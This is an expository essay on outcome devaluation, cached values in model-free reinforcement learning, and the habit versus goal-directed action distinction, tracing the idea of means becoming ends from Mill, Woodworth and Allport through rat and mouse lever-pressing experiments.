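# Cached action values, outcome devaluation and habits that outlive their ends

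## Acting for a reward that has lost its worth: the question and its terms

An animal, person or machine that learns from reward can keep working for an outcome that is no longer worth anything to it. Since about 1980, psychologists have studied this using outcome devaluation, which means making an outcome less wanted after training, for instance by feeding an animal until it is full or by pairing the food with illness. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, explain the persistence by how some learners store their experience. The behaviour also bears on the older question, in philosophy and psychology, of whether someone who first wanted a thing as a means can come to want it for its own sake.

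In the standard experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers sugar pellets, and after some days it presses steadily. The experimenter then moves it to a cage without a lever, lets it eat sugar, and injects it with lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. After a few such pairings, the rat stops eating the sugar. The experimenter then returns it to the first cage, where the lever is still in place but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

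The rat has never pressed the lever and then felt sick, so it hasn't learned directly that pressing is bad. If it holds back, it must have combined two separate lessons, that the lever brings sugar and that sugar brings sickness. Only some learners can do this.

### Two ways of choosing

In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that a learner receives from moment to moment and is trained to get more of. No such number can be identified in a rat, so for animals the word means the worth of an outcome such as food. A learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Many learners derive their policy from values, which are estimates of all the reward that will follow an action, including reward that comes later. Walking to the cupboard provides no food itself, but it has a high value because it leads to breakfast.

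A model-based learner chooses by predicting the outcomes of its actions and valuing them at the time of choice. Its model represents what leads to what and how much each outcome is worth. The rat's illness changes only the value of sugar in this model. When a model-based rat returns to the lever, it predicts that pressing will produce sugar, which now has negative value, so it does something else without needing further practice with the lever. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman describe this as a local change in the model with global effects, because the learner computes its values as it chooses.

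A model-free learner has no representation of which outcome follows an action. It chooses without looking ahead, using cached values, which are stored estimates, built from past experience, of the future reward that follows an action or state. After each press, the learner compares what it got, plus the value of the situation it has now reached, with what it had expected. The difference is a prediction error, and the learner adjusts the cached value by a fraction of that error. It can make this adjustment only when it performs the action. It pressed nothing in the cage without a lever, so the cached value of pressing is as high after the illness as before it. When the learner returns to the lever, it presses because of this high value, which is now stale, meaning that it no longer matches what the action leads to.

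The learner cannot subtract the sugar from its estimate because, as Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, the cached value is a single total for everything that used to follow the action, and the learner has kept no record of the parts. In their example, a driver who relied only on cached values could hear that the usual road was closed and still set off along it, because those values would change only after the driver had met the road block.

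Choosing by cached values can be sensible because it only requires picking the largest number, while planning takes time and effort, and more of both the further ahead the planner looks. Drummond and Niv add that model-free choice is optimal once the values have settled, so in a stable world the simpler method eventually does as well as planning. Devaluation removes that stability by changing the world or the animal's own body.

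A small example with invented numbers shows why the experimenter disconnects the lever. Suppose the stored value of pressing is 10 and that of grooming is 2, and each press moves the stored value of pressing one tenth of the way towards what the press yields. Illness then lowers the worth of sugar to minus 5. A model-based learner compares minus 5 with 2 and grooms from the start. A model-free learner compares 10 with 2 and presses. If the lever still delivered sugar, every press would yield minus 5, and the model-free learner would stop after eight presses, when its stored value fell below 2. An observer could easily mistake that for foresight. With the lever disconnected, every press yields 0, and a model-free learner's stored value takes sixteen presses to fall below 2, whether or not it has been ill.

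In an extinction test, the action produces nothing, so the agent cannot learn during the test that the outcome has changed. Almost any learner eventually stops acting when nothing comes, so stopping does not show that it has taken the illness into account. The important comparison is between animals that have gone off the sugar and animals that still like it, and whether the first group presses less, especially from the first minutes.

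### Habits and goal-directed actions

Psychologists distinguished goal-directed actions from habits before anyone connected the distinction with these two kinds of learner. An action is goal-directed if it depends on knowing what it brings about and on currently wanting that outcome. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, adopt a fuller definition from the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. It requires that the animal represents the outcome while it acts, that it relies on knowledge of how the action causes the outcome, and that its choice follows the outcome's motivational value. Shea and colleagues call sensitivity to devaluation the "litmus test" for such action.

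In this literature, a habit is a learned action that does not change when its outcome loses its worth. The everyday meaning is looser and includes brushing one's teeth every night without thinking about it. In the technical sense, that is a habit only if the person would carry on after she had stopped caring about her teeth. Drummond and Niv give a better everyday example, in which a person who has moved house takes the turning for the old address while busy talking to a friend.

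A habit is defined by something the action fails to respond to, which leaves open what produces the action. A 2005 computational account explained habits with cached values, and many researchers now treat habits and model-free learning as the same thing. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues object that a habit need not involve any expectation of reward and may rest on a plain link between a stimulus and a response. Watching the behaviour doesn't help much in identifying a habit, because pressing for sugar and pressing from habit look the same. Dickinson concluded in 1985 that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training behind it.

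### Final and instrumental ends

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake and not for what it leads to. An instrumental end is something an agent wants only because it leads to something else it wants. An agent can also want the same thing for both reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. Such mixed cases don't count as instrumental ends because of the word "only" in the definition.

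This report uses "final" for what many philosophers call "intrinsic" value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that writers on value treat two contrasts as one: the contrast between ends and means, and the contrast between unconditional goodness and goodness that depends on something further. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, likewise separate final value, which a thing has as an end, from intrinsic value, which depends on the thing's internal properties. A man may treasure a pen for its own sake because his grandmother wrote with it, and the reason then lies in the pen's history rather than in its ink and steel. Similarly, if a rat could want a lever's movement for its own sake, the reason would lie in the lever's past association with sugar, since little else about the lever would make its movement worth wanting.

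How a want arose is a separate question from what it is for now. Someone who took up baking to save money may now care about the baking itself. One could find out by taking the saving away and seeing whether she still bakes. Devaluation looks like the same test applied to a rat: if it keeps pressing the lever after the sugar has lost its worth, it must be pressing for the sake of something else.

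But the test works only if the agent has taken the change into account. A baker who has not heard that flour has doubled in price also goes on baking, and she still does it to save money. In a model-free learner, the reward's loss of worth has not changed the cached value used to select the action. Its persistence could therefore resemble that of a baker who no longer cares about money, or that of one who has not heard about the price.

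### Three readings of continued pressing

Suppose the rat presses as fast as rats that still like sugar, but it would leave a pellet untouched if one appeared.

The rat may have made a mistake about reward. On this view, its goal has stayed the same, and the outdated cached value is a false estimate of how to reach it. The rat resembles a customer who walks to a shop that closed last week, except that the rat has in some sense learned of the change, since it refuses the sugar, but the estimate that selects its actions has not been updated. According to Shea and colleagues, the habit system treats outcomes merely as reinforcers and does not distinguish quenching thirst from filling the stomach. If so, the rat's error can only be an overestimate of how well pressing the lever turns out, not a false belief that the lever brings good sugar.

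The pressing may instead be a movement with no aim, triggered by the sight of the lever as a blink is triggered by a puff of air. Edward Thorndike, an early theorist of animal learning, thought that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response but forms no part of what the animal learns. A learner of this kind stores a policy but no values, so it has no estimate that could be wrong. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* sets out the standard distinction. Associations are enough to explain a response, but explaining a purposive action requires making sense of it in light of the agent's purpose. Philosophers of desire also need the distinction, because a woman can tend to stutter without wanting to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many of them therefore require more than a disposition to behave in a certain way. On their account, to desire something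 is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about.

The rat may instead have acquired a new final end, so that it wants to press, or wants the lever to go down, whatever happens to the sugar. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder has proposed how this sort of thing could happen. A small child wants a dry bottom and a full stomach for their own sake, and its mother's presence often comes just before both. Schroeder suggests that the learning that follows each satisfaction tends to make the child desire her presence for its own sake, whether or not the child grasps that she is useful. His case concerns a parent, and extending it to a lever takes further argument. If the extension holds, the rat is making no mistake, because it gets what it wants with every press.

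The rat's continued pressing fits all of these readings. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, gives the general reason, which is that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. If we assume the rat's estimate is outdated, its pressing is evidence that it still wants reward, but if we assume the estimate is accurate, the same pressing is evidence that it wants something other than sugar. If the lever merely triggers the movement, there is no thought or want to infer. Calling the pressing a habit does not narrow the choice, since the rat meets the technical definition on every reading.

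How long the rat keeps pressing would also help narrow down the explanation. A cached value falls with every unrewarded press, so a mistaken estimate should correct itself, while a rat that wants to press for its own sake has no reason to stop before it tires. But the kind of stimulus-response link Thorndike proposed, as Drummond and Niv describe it, weakens only when the response has unpleasant results. Very long persistence would therefore count against a mistaken estimate without showing that the rat had a new end.

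Another useful observation is whether the rat finds a new way to press the lever when a barrier blocks it. A rat that wants the lever down should look for a way round, but if the lever only triggers a movement, that movement should not occur. Finding a way round would be good evidence that the behaviour is more than a triggered movement. It would not show that the value estimate was sound, because a place or a state can have a stale value just as an action can, and a model-free learner can learn new actions that lead to a state it overvalues. A short extinction test with one lever yields neither observation.

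Part of the question would remain even if we fully understood the mechanism. We know exactly how the invented learner described earlier works. It has a value of 10 for pressing, a value of 2 for grooming, and a rule for changing them. But we can still ask whether the 10 is an estimate of reward or a measure of how much the learner wants to press. The learner corrects it in response to errors, as it would a prediction, and acts on it, as it would a want. Which description is right depends on what it takes to want something, which cannot be settled by counting lever presses.

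## Means that become ends: Mill, Woodworth and Allport, 1861 to 1961

In *Utilitarianism*, first published in 1861, John Stuart Mill described people who go on pursuing money after losing interest in what it buys. This was more than a century before psychologists began devaluing sugar in experiments on rats. Such people were a problem for Mill's moral theory, because he argued that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. His evidence was that people actually desire it, so he also had to show that they desire nothing else for its own sake. Yet he admitted that some people want money for itself, and that others want virtue in the same way.

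Mill explained this by association. Money is originally worth no more than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people want it for what it will buy. Because they associate it with those things, they come to want it for itself. Mill observed that the wish to possess money is often stronger than the wish to use it, and that it can keep growing as the desires that money could satisfy fade. Power and fame were less clear examples because both seem to bring some immediate pleasure, such as the enjoyment of being obeyed, so a person may never have wanted them merely as means.

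Mill thought the love of virtue develops in the same way as the love of money. People first want virtue only because it leads to pleasure or protects them from pain, but they can come to love it even on occasions when it does not have its usual good effects. He approved of this because he thought that people who love virtue in this way do the most for the general happiness.

Mill said that money and virtue had become parts of happiness, so that he could keep happiness as the only end. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore replied that Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and that coins are not part of anybody's pleasant feelings. According to Moore, Mill had abolished the distinction between means and ends that his own theory depended on.

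This is a good objection to the theory. If a miser wants coins for the pleasure of having them, they are still a means to something else. If he wants the coins themselves, happiness is not the only final end. Mill's observation about misers holds in both cases, because the miser's pursuit of money no longer depends on what money buys. But the observation cannot show whether money has become a final end, because removing one outcome of a means may leave another in place, such as the pleasure of having money.

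Mill also wrote that we can will from habit what we no longer desire for itself. Sometimes a person acts from habit before noticing it. At other times he acts knowingly and against his own considered preference, as people with harmful indulgences often do. A person of settled virtue also acts from habit, but in line with what he generally intends. Mill thus distinguished the miser, who still wants money, from someone who continues only from habit, but he offered no way for an observer to tell them apart.

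### Woodworth's mechanisms and drives

In *Dynamic Psychology*, the American psychologist Robert Woodworth (1918) separated the question of how someone does a thing from the question of why. How a baseball pitcher aims and controls the curve of the ball is a question about mechanism, while why he is playing at all, or why he tries harder against one batter than another, is a question about drive, or what sets behaviour going.

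Woodworth thought that a drive was just a mechanism that was already active and was stimulating other mechanisms. When a hunting dog loses the trail, it searches until it finds the trail again. If each step were only a response to the scent, the dog would stop. Woodworth inferred that the sight or smell of prey had aroused the mechanism for devouring it, and that this mechanism was driving the search because the devouring could not yet be completed. In principle, any mechanism could drive others in this way, including one that had begun as a preparation for something else.

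Woodworth thought this was common in human life. A man may go into business for the money and become interested in its problems as he masters them. People who have a practical reason to move a heavy stone soon treat the job as a contest with the stone. A chess player is motivated by an interest in chess that he acquired by learning the game, and Woodworth saw no point in tracing that interest to a general instinct of curiosity.

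But Woodworth held that a mechanism becomes a drive only when it works fairly well and has not yet become entirely automatic. In his view, an activity stops being interesting once it has lost all difficulty, so the businessman's motive lasts only if his work does not become routine.

These examples show interest developing alongside the original motive without replacing it. The businessman still earns his living, and the stone still needs to be moved. If the business stopped paying, he might lose interest. Better evidence would come from people whose original reason for acting has disappeared.

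### Allport's sailor, miser and workman

Gordon Allport, a personality psychologist, collected examples of such people to argue against theories that traced every adult motive to a few inborn ones. William McDougall had derived a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac from the parental instinct, and psychoanalysts attributed many interests to the sexual instinct. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) proposed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves. He described a motive's remaining tie to its origin as "historical, not functional", like a grown tree's tie to the seed that no longer feeds it.

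In Allport's first example, a man goes to sea to earn a living. He comes to associate the sea with being fed, and so to love it. Years later he is a wealthy banker who no longer needs the wages, but he still longs for the sea, and the longing may even grow. In another example, a miser who learned thrift when he was poor goes on hoarding after the need has passed. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when nobody praises careful work and his standards lose him money. A mother at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears the law and her neighbours' opinion. She comes to love him, and stands by him even when he grows up to be a criminal and the neighbours blame her for indulging him.

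Allport offered these cases as common sense and documented none of them. He assumed that the sailor first loved the sea because it gave him a living. If the sailor also enjoyed the company or the open air, becoming a banker removed only one of several reasons for going to sea. The workman is a better example because he now loses something by being careful and, unlike the baker who had not heard about the price of flour, presumably knows it. But he may be working carefully to keep his good opinion of himself, in which case the careful work is still a means.

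Of Allport's human evidence, an industrial finding comes closest to an experiment that removes the reward. Workers sped up when their employers offered special incentives, and they kept up the faster pace after the incentives ended. Allport gave no figures. The workers may have learned quicker methods, which they would have had no reason to abandon.

### The evidence from rats

Allport cited several animal experiments, although he did not think that a principle of human psychology needed support from animals. These experiments are useful here because an experimenter can control why a rat first does something and then remove that reason.

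J. D. Dodgson's 1917 work resembles a devaluation test. His rats learned a habit while hungry and, in Allport's summary, often performed it after eating their fill. A full stomach lowers the value of food, so hunger cannot explain why they carried on. But Allport did not report how often the full rats performed the habit or whether hungry rats performed it more often. If hungry rats performed it twice as often, the habit would still have depended heavily on the value of food. Allport also did not say whether the habit still produced food. If it did, a full rat might have continued out of a slight remaining appetite.

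In 1933, H. C. Gilhousen studied rats that had learned a long and difficult path to a goal. When he offered them a short and easy one, they kept to the long path for a time, even after they had learned the short one. Allport concluded that old and useless habits have considerable power in their own right. But the long path was still useful, because it led to a goal that had lost none of its value. The rats were slow to adopt a better means, which is weak evidence that the old means had become an end. The words "for a time" also suggest that most of them eventually switched to the short path.

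W. C. Olson's experiment was the best controlled of the three, because he had a comparison group and checked whether the original cause of the behavior had gone. He put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats scratched and cleaned them. Four days later he applied it again. From then on, these rats made significantly more cleaning movements than untreated rats. A month after the experiment began, they were still making a great many, although he could see no remaining irritation under a microscope.

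His result is good evidence that behaviour can outlast its cause by some weeks, but weak evidence that the rats had acquired a new motive. Rats scratch irritated ears without having to learn that scratching helps, and repeated irritation may have made the movement easier to trigger. Allport called the scratching a "habit spasm", a term that fits an aimless movement better than something a rat wants to do.

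### McDougall's objection and Allport's concession

In 1920, McDougall attacked the idea that mechanisms become drives. He asked why, if they did, skills do not gain more driving force as we perfect them. People have practised walking, speaking and dressing for most of their lives, yet they normally do these things to achieve something else.

McDougall developed the objection in a chapter of *An Introduction to Social Psychology* that he had first written for *Psychologies of 1930*, a collection by Adler, Bentley and colleagues. His theory, which he called hormic psychology, held that all striving ultimately draws on inborn impulses. A person has an immense number of capacities, from reciting the alphabet to solving quadratic equations. Even if each were also a tendency to exercise itself, that would not explain why only a few operate at any moment. McDougall argued that inborn impulses activate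 whichever capacities serve them. For example, a man may go decades without reciting a nursery rhyme, then recite it again when he has children to amuse.

The nursery rhyme shows that people can have some capacities without being driven to use them. McDougall wanted the stronger conclusion that no capacity has any driving power, but he admitted that he could not prove it and left the burden of proof with his opponents. The alphabet does not count against Woodworth either, because he had already excluded performances that have become entirely automatic.

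Allport accepted much of the objection. He wrote that a child learning to walk or dress often does it for its own sake, and that a new driver has an impulse to master driving. Once they have perfected the skill, they use it only when some other motive requires it. He therefore held that talents motivate people while they are still imperfect, and habits while they are still forming. Allport thought that lasting interests fit this rule because nobody ever completes them, since a scholar always has another problem and a craftsman can always improve. In a footnote he allowed some exceptions, such as people who seem to like walking or talking for its own sake.

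Allport presented this limit as a correction of Woodworth, although Woodworth had stated nearly the same one nineteen years earlier. By Allport's account, a fully automatic habit is not a functionally autonomous motive. A rat that has come to press a lever automatically through repetition would therefore not have such a motive, even if nothing it still wanted could explain the pressing. Dickinson later used the term "behavioural autonomy" for responding that no longer depends on the current value of its outcome. The term sounds like Allport's phrase but covers behaviour that Allport excluded.

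The concession also weakens Allport's evidence. Dodgson's rats repeated a habit they had already learned, and Olson's rats had no scratching skill to perfect. Both experiments may show that behaviour can outlast its original reason, but the revised theory requires more than persistence. Among the human examples, the workman still fits, because he can always do a better job. But the banker who misses the sea need not have any unfinished task as a sailor, and the city-dweller who longs for his native hills has nothing to complete there.

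### Bertocci, McClelland and the revision of 1961

In 1940 Peter Bertocci published a critique of Allport's theory of motivation. He and Allport disagreed in part about whether a motive that seems independent might still draw its strength from an inborn one. Allport replied that it is more reasonable to take a motive at face value unless somebody proves that an instinct or an infantile fixation sustains it, and that such proofs are rare. Ten years earlier, McDougall had put the burden of proof on the other side. Neither default is very persuasive, because how far we should trust appearances depends on how often seemingly independent motives have hidden support, which was the point in dispute.

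In 1942, David McClelland criticized Allport's idea of functional autonomy, treating it as slow extinction. Extinction is the gradual decline of a learned response after its reward stops. In McClelland's view, Allport had mistaken a habit that was fading slowly for a motive that sustained itself.

The invented learner of the previous section shows how easily this could happen. It gave up the lever after sixteen unrewarded presses, each of which moved its stored value one tenth of the way towards zero. If each press moved the value only one hundredth of the way, the learner would give up after 161. An experimenter who stopped watching after a hundred presses might conclude that the learner no longer needed a reward, although its stored value was falling with every press.

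McClelland's explanation fits the animal experiments well. Gilhousen's rats kept to the long path only for a time, and Allport acknowledged that Olson's experiment did not show whether the scratching was permanent. The explanation can also account for the banker, though less directly. A response weakens through extinction when someone performs it without reward. The banker has left the sea and no longer performs the response, so his old attachment could last for decades because it has had no chance to extinguish.

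The workman is harder to explain by slow extinction. He does careful work every day, and if it really brings him nothing else, his care should gradually decline. Slow extinction also cannot explain a motive that grows stronger after its reward has gone. Mill said this of the love of money, and Allport said it of the longing for the sea, but neither measured the growth. The experiments that Allport cited for it concerned other things. I. Kendig found that people's tendency to persist with a task was stronger after an empty interval, and C. E. Smith found that a conditioned fear was harder to remove after a day's delay, but both periods were far shorter than a sailor's retirement.

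In *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961), Allport distinguished two forms of functional autonomy. In perseverative autonomy, a mechanism started by one motive keeps itself going, at least for a time. He put the rat experiments in this category, along with addiction and attachment to familiar routines. Propriate autonomy applies to a person's interests, sentiments and values. The name comes from "proprium", Allport's word for what a person regards as central to himself. Propriate motives influence what someone notices, remembers and thinks about, and together they form a self-image or a style of life. Allport considered propriate autonomy much more important than perseverative autonomy.

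The division partly answers McClelland. Allport no longer needed the rats to support his claims about mature people, and a mechanism that sustains itself for a time may well be a habit that is slowly fading. He could also point out that slow extinction does not explain why a motive seeks new goals, and according to the 1961 book, a motive is autonomous to the extent that it does so. A banker whose old habits are merely fading might still walk to the harbour on Sundays. If he also learns navigation, buys a boat and changes his plans when the harbour closes, he is doing things that his years as a sailor never rewarded.

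Such behaviour is much better evidence of wanting than persistence alone, but it does not show that the want is independent of its origin. In 1937 Allport had cited experiments in which people with strong artistic interests responded faster to words connected with art and remembered more of the art news in a newspaper. The results suggest that an interest directs attention, but they do not show why the person first took up art or whether the original reason has gone. A painter who still hoped above all to impress his father might produce the same results.

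For this reason the division does not answer Bertocci. An inborn desire for admiration or mastery could also make someone seek new goals and organise his life around them. Allport admitted in 1961 that one cannot always tell whether a motive rests on a drive, a childhood fixation or wholly adult concerns, and allowed that motives might be autonomous to different degrees. He explained that motives become autonomous because doing so belongs to the core of man's purposive nature. McDougall had also appealed to that nature, and had concluded that it consisted of inborn impulses.

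## The devaluation experiments on rats, from 1980

Allport's account of Dodgson's full rats lacked a comparison with hungry ones. From 1980, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, psychologists at the University of Cambridge, ran lever-pressing experiments that made this kind of comparison and controlled for other things that might make a rat press less.

If reward only strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, as Thorndike proposed, a rat that no longer wants a food should keep pressing the lever as much as before, until a press delivers that food. Adams's first experiments, published in 1980, supported this prediction, since devaluing the food had no effect on pressing in extinction. In 1981 he and Dickinson reported that it did have an effect. By 1983 they could obtain either result by changing how they trained the rats.

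### What each step rules out

In their 1981 work, Adams and Dickinson used two kinds of food pellet. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind, while a dispenser delivered the other kind free, regardless of what the rats did. The researchers then used lithium chloride to make some rats averse to the food they had earned and others averse to the free food. In the extinction test, the rats averse to the earned food pressed the lever less than those averse to the free food.

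Because the rats had no lever while they were learning to dislike the food, the illness could not have punished pressing directly, but it could still have made them sluggish or timid. Experimenters often control for this by giving a second group the same food and injections on different days, so that these rats are ill just as often but keep their appetite for the food. This does not rule out the possibility that rats press less because they also dislike the cage where they used to eat the food. The free pellets in the 1981 experiment control for that, because both groups had learned to dislike a food they used to eat beside the lever, but only one group had obtained that food by pressing.

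The extinction test keeps the rat from learning that pressing now brings something nasty. Afterwards, the experimenter can reconnect the lever and see whether the rat will work for the devalued food. This reacquisition test matters most when devaluation made no difference in extinction, because a critic could then suggest that the aversion was too weak, or that it had not carried over from the place where the rat was poisoned to the cage with the lever. Both suggestions become implausible if pressing fails to recover once it delivers the food again. A weakness of the test is that the rat tastes the food during it, and later experiments showed that an animal may need to taste a devalued food again before the devaluation affects its behavior.

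Instead of using poison, many later experimenters let the animal eat one food until it wanted no more, and on another day let it fill up on a different food. The animal is full both times, so a difference in pressing must come from the particular food it has tired of. Dodgson's experiment would have been much more informative with a second food. Each animal can also serve as its own control in this design.

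### Limited and extended training

In 1982 Adams varied how much training rats received before he devalued the food. Some made 100 rewarded lever presses and others made 500. Devaluation reduced pressing in the 100-press group but had no detectable effect in the 500-press group.

Adams's finding may reconcile the results of 1980 and 1981, since rats that had already formed a habit would have shown no effect of devaluation. Two separate experiments cannot establish that, and small groups or erratic animals can also hide an effect. The absence of an effect in Adams's overtrained rats is more convincing than a single null result would be, because a similar procedure did detect an effect in rats with less training.

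Researchers at Cardiff University later obtained both results in the same animals. Each rat learned to press one lever in one cage and another lever in a second, visibly different cage, for different foods. By the end it had earned about 500 rewards from the first lever and 50 from the second. The researchers then gave it free access to one of the foods for an hour and tested both levers without delivering any food. Ten rats with intact brains pressed the second lever less when they had filled up on the food it used to deliver. Which food they had eaten made no detectable difference to how much they pressed the first lever.

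The Cardiff researchers also counted how often the rats went to the tray where food arrived. Rats that had eaten their fill of a food visited its tray less often, after both short and long training. The overtrained rats had therefore registered that the food was worth less, even though they kept pressing as though nothing had changed.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found a similar effect of training in mice whose heads were held still, which allows a microscope to follow the same brain cells for days. The mice pressed for drops of a chocolate or vanilla drink. At first, every press delivered a drop. Then, for one day, a drop became available after 15 seconds on average. Some mice then had two days with an average wait of 30 seconds, and others had seven. After drinking their usual flavour freely for 45 minutes, the mice given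 two days pressed less than they did after drinking the other flavour. The mice given seven days pressed about equally after either flavour.

Manusky and colleagues added a test in which the drink kept its value but pressing delayed it. Drops arrived every 20 seconds without any pressing, and each press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others, so they received fewer drops. They also pressed more the next day, when no drops came. Devaluation alone cannot show that a habit can keep an animal from something it still wants, because a rat that presses for unwanted sugar in extinction loses only effort.

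Not everyone has found that longer training produces habits. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a 2002 paper by Colwill and Triola as a contrary result. Colwill and Rescorla had also found in 1985 that the amount of training did not change the effect of devaluation. Their rats had learned more than one action for more than one reward, which turned out to affect whether longer training produced habits.

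### Ratio and interval schedules

In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared two schedules for rewarding a rat's presses with food. On a ratio schedule, food follows a certain number of presses, which experimenters usually vary around an average. On an interval schedule, food follows the first press after a certain time has passed, and earlier presses produce nothing. They trained one group on each schedule, paired the food with illness and tested both groups in extinction. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio group but not in the interval group. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) write in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* that interval schedules generally favour habits even when experimenters equate the amount of training or the chance that a press will be rewarded.

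The two schedules differ in how much a rat gains by pressing faster. Suppose a ratio schedule delivers a pellet for one press in 20 on average. A rat that presses 10 times a minute gets half a pellet a minute, and if it doubles its rate it gets twice as much. Now suppose an interval schedule makes a pellet available after a minute on average, and the rat presses at random moments. At 10 presses a minute it gets about 0.91 pellets a minute, and doubling its rate raises that only to about 0.95. Pressing is just as necessary on the interval schedule, since a rat that never presses gets nothing, but a rat that presses steadily has little opportunity to discover this.

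### Dickinson's explanation

Dickinson drew these findings together in 1985, in a paper subtitled "the development of behavioural autonomy". The pressing of a habitual rat is autonomous only in the sense that it is the same whether the devalued food is the one the rat used to earn or a different one. The rat still presses less when it is generally less hungry.

He proposed that an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences a correlation between how fast it responds and how often reward comes. Early in training, a rat presses irregularly. It might press 20 times in one minute and get a pellet, then groom in the next and get nothing, so its recent experience contains plenty of evidence that pressing brings food. After long training, it presses at nearly the same rate all the time. The Cardiff rats reached about 15 presses a minute on their familiar lever. If a rat does this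 every minute, some minutes still bring more pellets than others, but only by chance. Pressing still brings food as well as it did before, but the rat's recent experience no longer provides evidence of this because it has no minutes without pressing for comparison.

This proposal is attractive because it explains two results with one quantity. Interval schedules weaken the correlation because extra presses earn little, while overtraining weakens it because the rat's rate hardly varies. On this view, repetition alone does not produce habits, so a rat could press thousands of times and remain goal-directed if something kept its rate varying.

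In *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, Phil Reed tested both parts of the proposal on people playing an investment game. Each key press invested money in an imaginary country, whose currency could later collapse. The collapse reduced investing only when returns had depended strongly on the rate of pressing and the players had learned to vary that rate. Even then, players pressed less within a burst but didn't start bursts any less often. If rats behave similarly, a simple count of their presses may combine the effects of a habit of starting and a goal-directed decision to continue.

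Work on interval schedules gives less support to the idea that more training produces habits. Garr and colleagues (2020) trained rats to press a single lever. Food became available every 15 seconds on average for some rats and every 45 seconds for others. After moderate training, devaluation affected pressing on the 15-second schedule but not on the 45-second one. After prolonged training, it affected pressing on the 45-second schedule too. On that schedule, more training made pressing goal-directed, the reverse of what Adams found.

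They suggested that what matters is how quickly food follows a press, and food more often follows quickly when it is frequent. Urcelay and Jonkman (2019) provide some support. Every press earned food in their experiment, but rats that had to wait 20 seconds for it never developed goal-directed control, whereas rats that got it immediately did. Even with such a delay, pressing more earns more food, at least over long stretches, so the correlation between pressing and food would not by itself obviously predict the failure.

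Dickinson has since included closeness in time in the theory, as a factor in habit. In the model Pérez and Dickinson propose in *A theory of actions and habits*, the correlation between the rates of responding and reward determines the strength of goal-directed control. Habit strength comes from the prediction error that a reward generates when it closely follows a response. The two strengths add up to the total tendency to press. In this model, a rat is seldom wholly goal-directed or wholly habitual, and a small effect of devaluation may mean that most of the pressing comes from habit.

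### Two actions and two foods

Overtrained rats can stay goal-directed if they have a second action that earns a different reward. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) let rats work on two levers at once, each delivering a different food at random intervals averaging a minute. Even after extensive training, devaluing one food reduced pressing on its lever. Other rats had a single lever and received the second food free, and they formed habits.

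Dickinson's explanation predicts this result. While a rat presses the left lever, it isn't pressing the right one and gets none of that lever's food, so each switch reminds it what each lever produces. A similar reason may explain why Colwill and Rescorla found no effect of training. The result also limits how far Adams's finding applies outside the laboratory, where animals rarely have only one way to get food.

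Hu and colleagues tested whether the rats must be free to choose. They alternated two levers, every five minutes in the first experiment, so that a rat could press only one at a time. Each lever delivered a different food, at random intervals averaging 15 seconds for one group and 90 for the other. After 15 days, the researchers devalued one food and tested the rats in extinction. Because the 15-second group had earned about three times as many rewards as the 90-second group, a second experiment swapped the groups' reward totals. In a third, both levers delivered the same food on different schedules.

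| Experiment | Average interval | Rewards earned per lever | Did devaluation reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 seconds | about 700 | No |
| First | 90 seconds | about 235 | Yes |
| Second | 15 seconds | about 235 | Yes |
| Second | 90 seconds | about 700 | Yes |
| Third | 15 seconds | about 235 | Yes |
| Third | 90 seconds | about 700 | Yes |

A habit appeared only when rewards were both frequent and numerous. The rats in the habitual group pressed less for the devalued food in the reacquisition test, so they had learned the aversion. But the group contained 12 rats, and the difference in devaluation's effect on the two groups in the first experiment did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The finding that goal-directed control persisted after 700 rewards is better supported, because it appeared in two experiments.

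The correlation account does not easily explain why Hu and colleagues' rats stayed goal-directed. In the account's usual form, the animal calculates the correlation over a short stretch of recent memory, which has to include both pressing and not pressing. These rats spent several minutes with one lever, had a minute's break, and then got the other, so one has to assume that a rat can compare episodes well separated in time. But if its memory extends that far, it is less clear why a rat overtrained on a single lever cannot remember its early training.

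In the third experiment, devaluation had a larger effect on the 15-second lever than on the 90-second one, yet the rats that no longer wanted the food still pressed the 15-second lever more, relative to their earlier rate. By then they had stopped eating the pellets altogether, so a lingering appetite cannot explain the remaining presses. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent reward builds both goal-directed and habitual strength faster. They describe this as speculative, but it fits the idea that the two kinds of strength add together.

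Training rats on two actions does not always protect against habit either. *Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which a signal indicated which of two levers rats should press. The rats mostly pressed the correct lever, and kept doing so after they had developed an aversion to the pellets. With a reliable signal, a rat may not need to keep track of what its pressing achieves.

### Recovering goal-directed control

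When an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever after the food has been devalued, it may have lost the knowledge that the lever brings that food, or it may still have that knowledge while something else controls the press. Experiments on the brain can distinguish these possibilities, as long as the intervention comes after the habit has formed.

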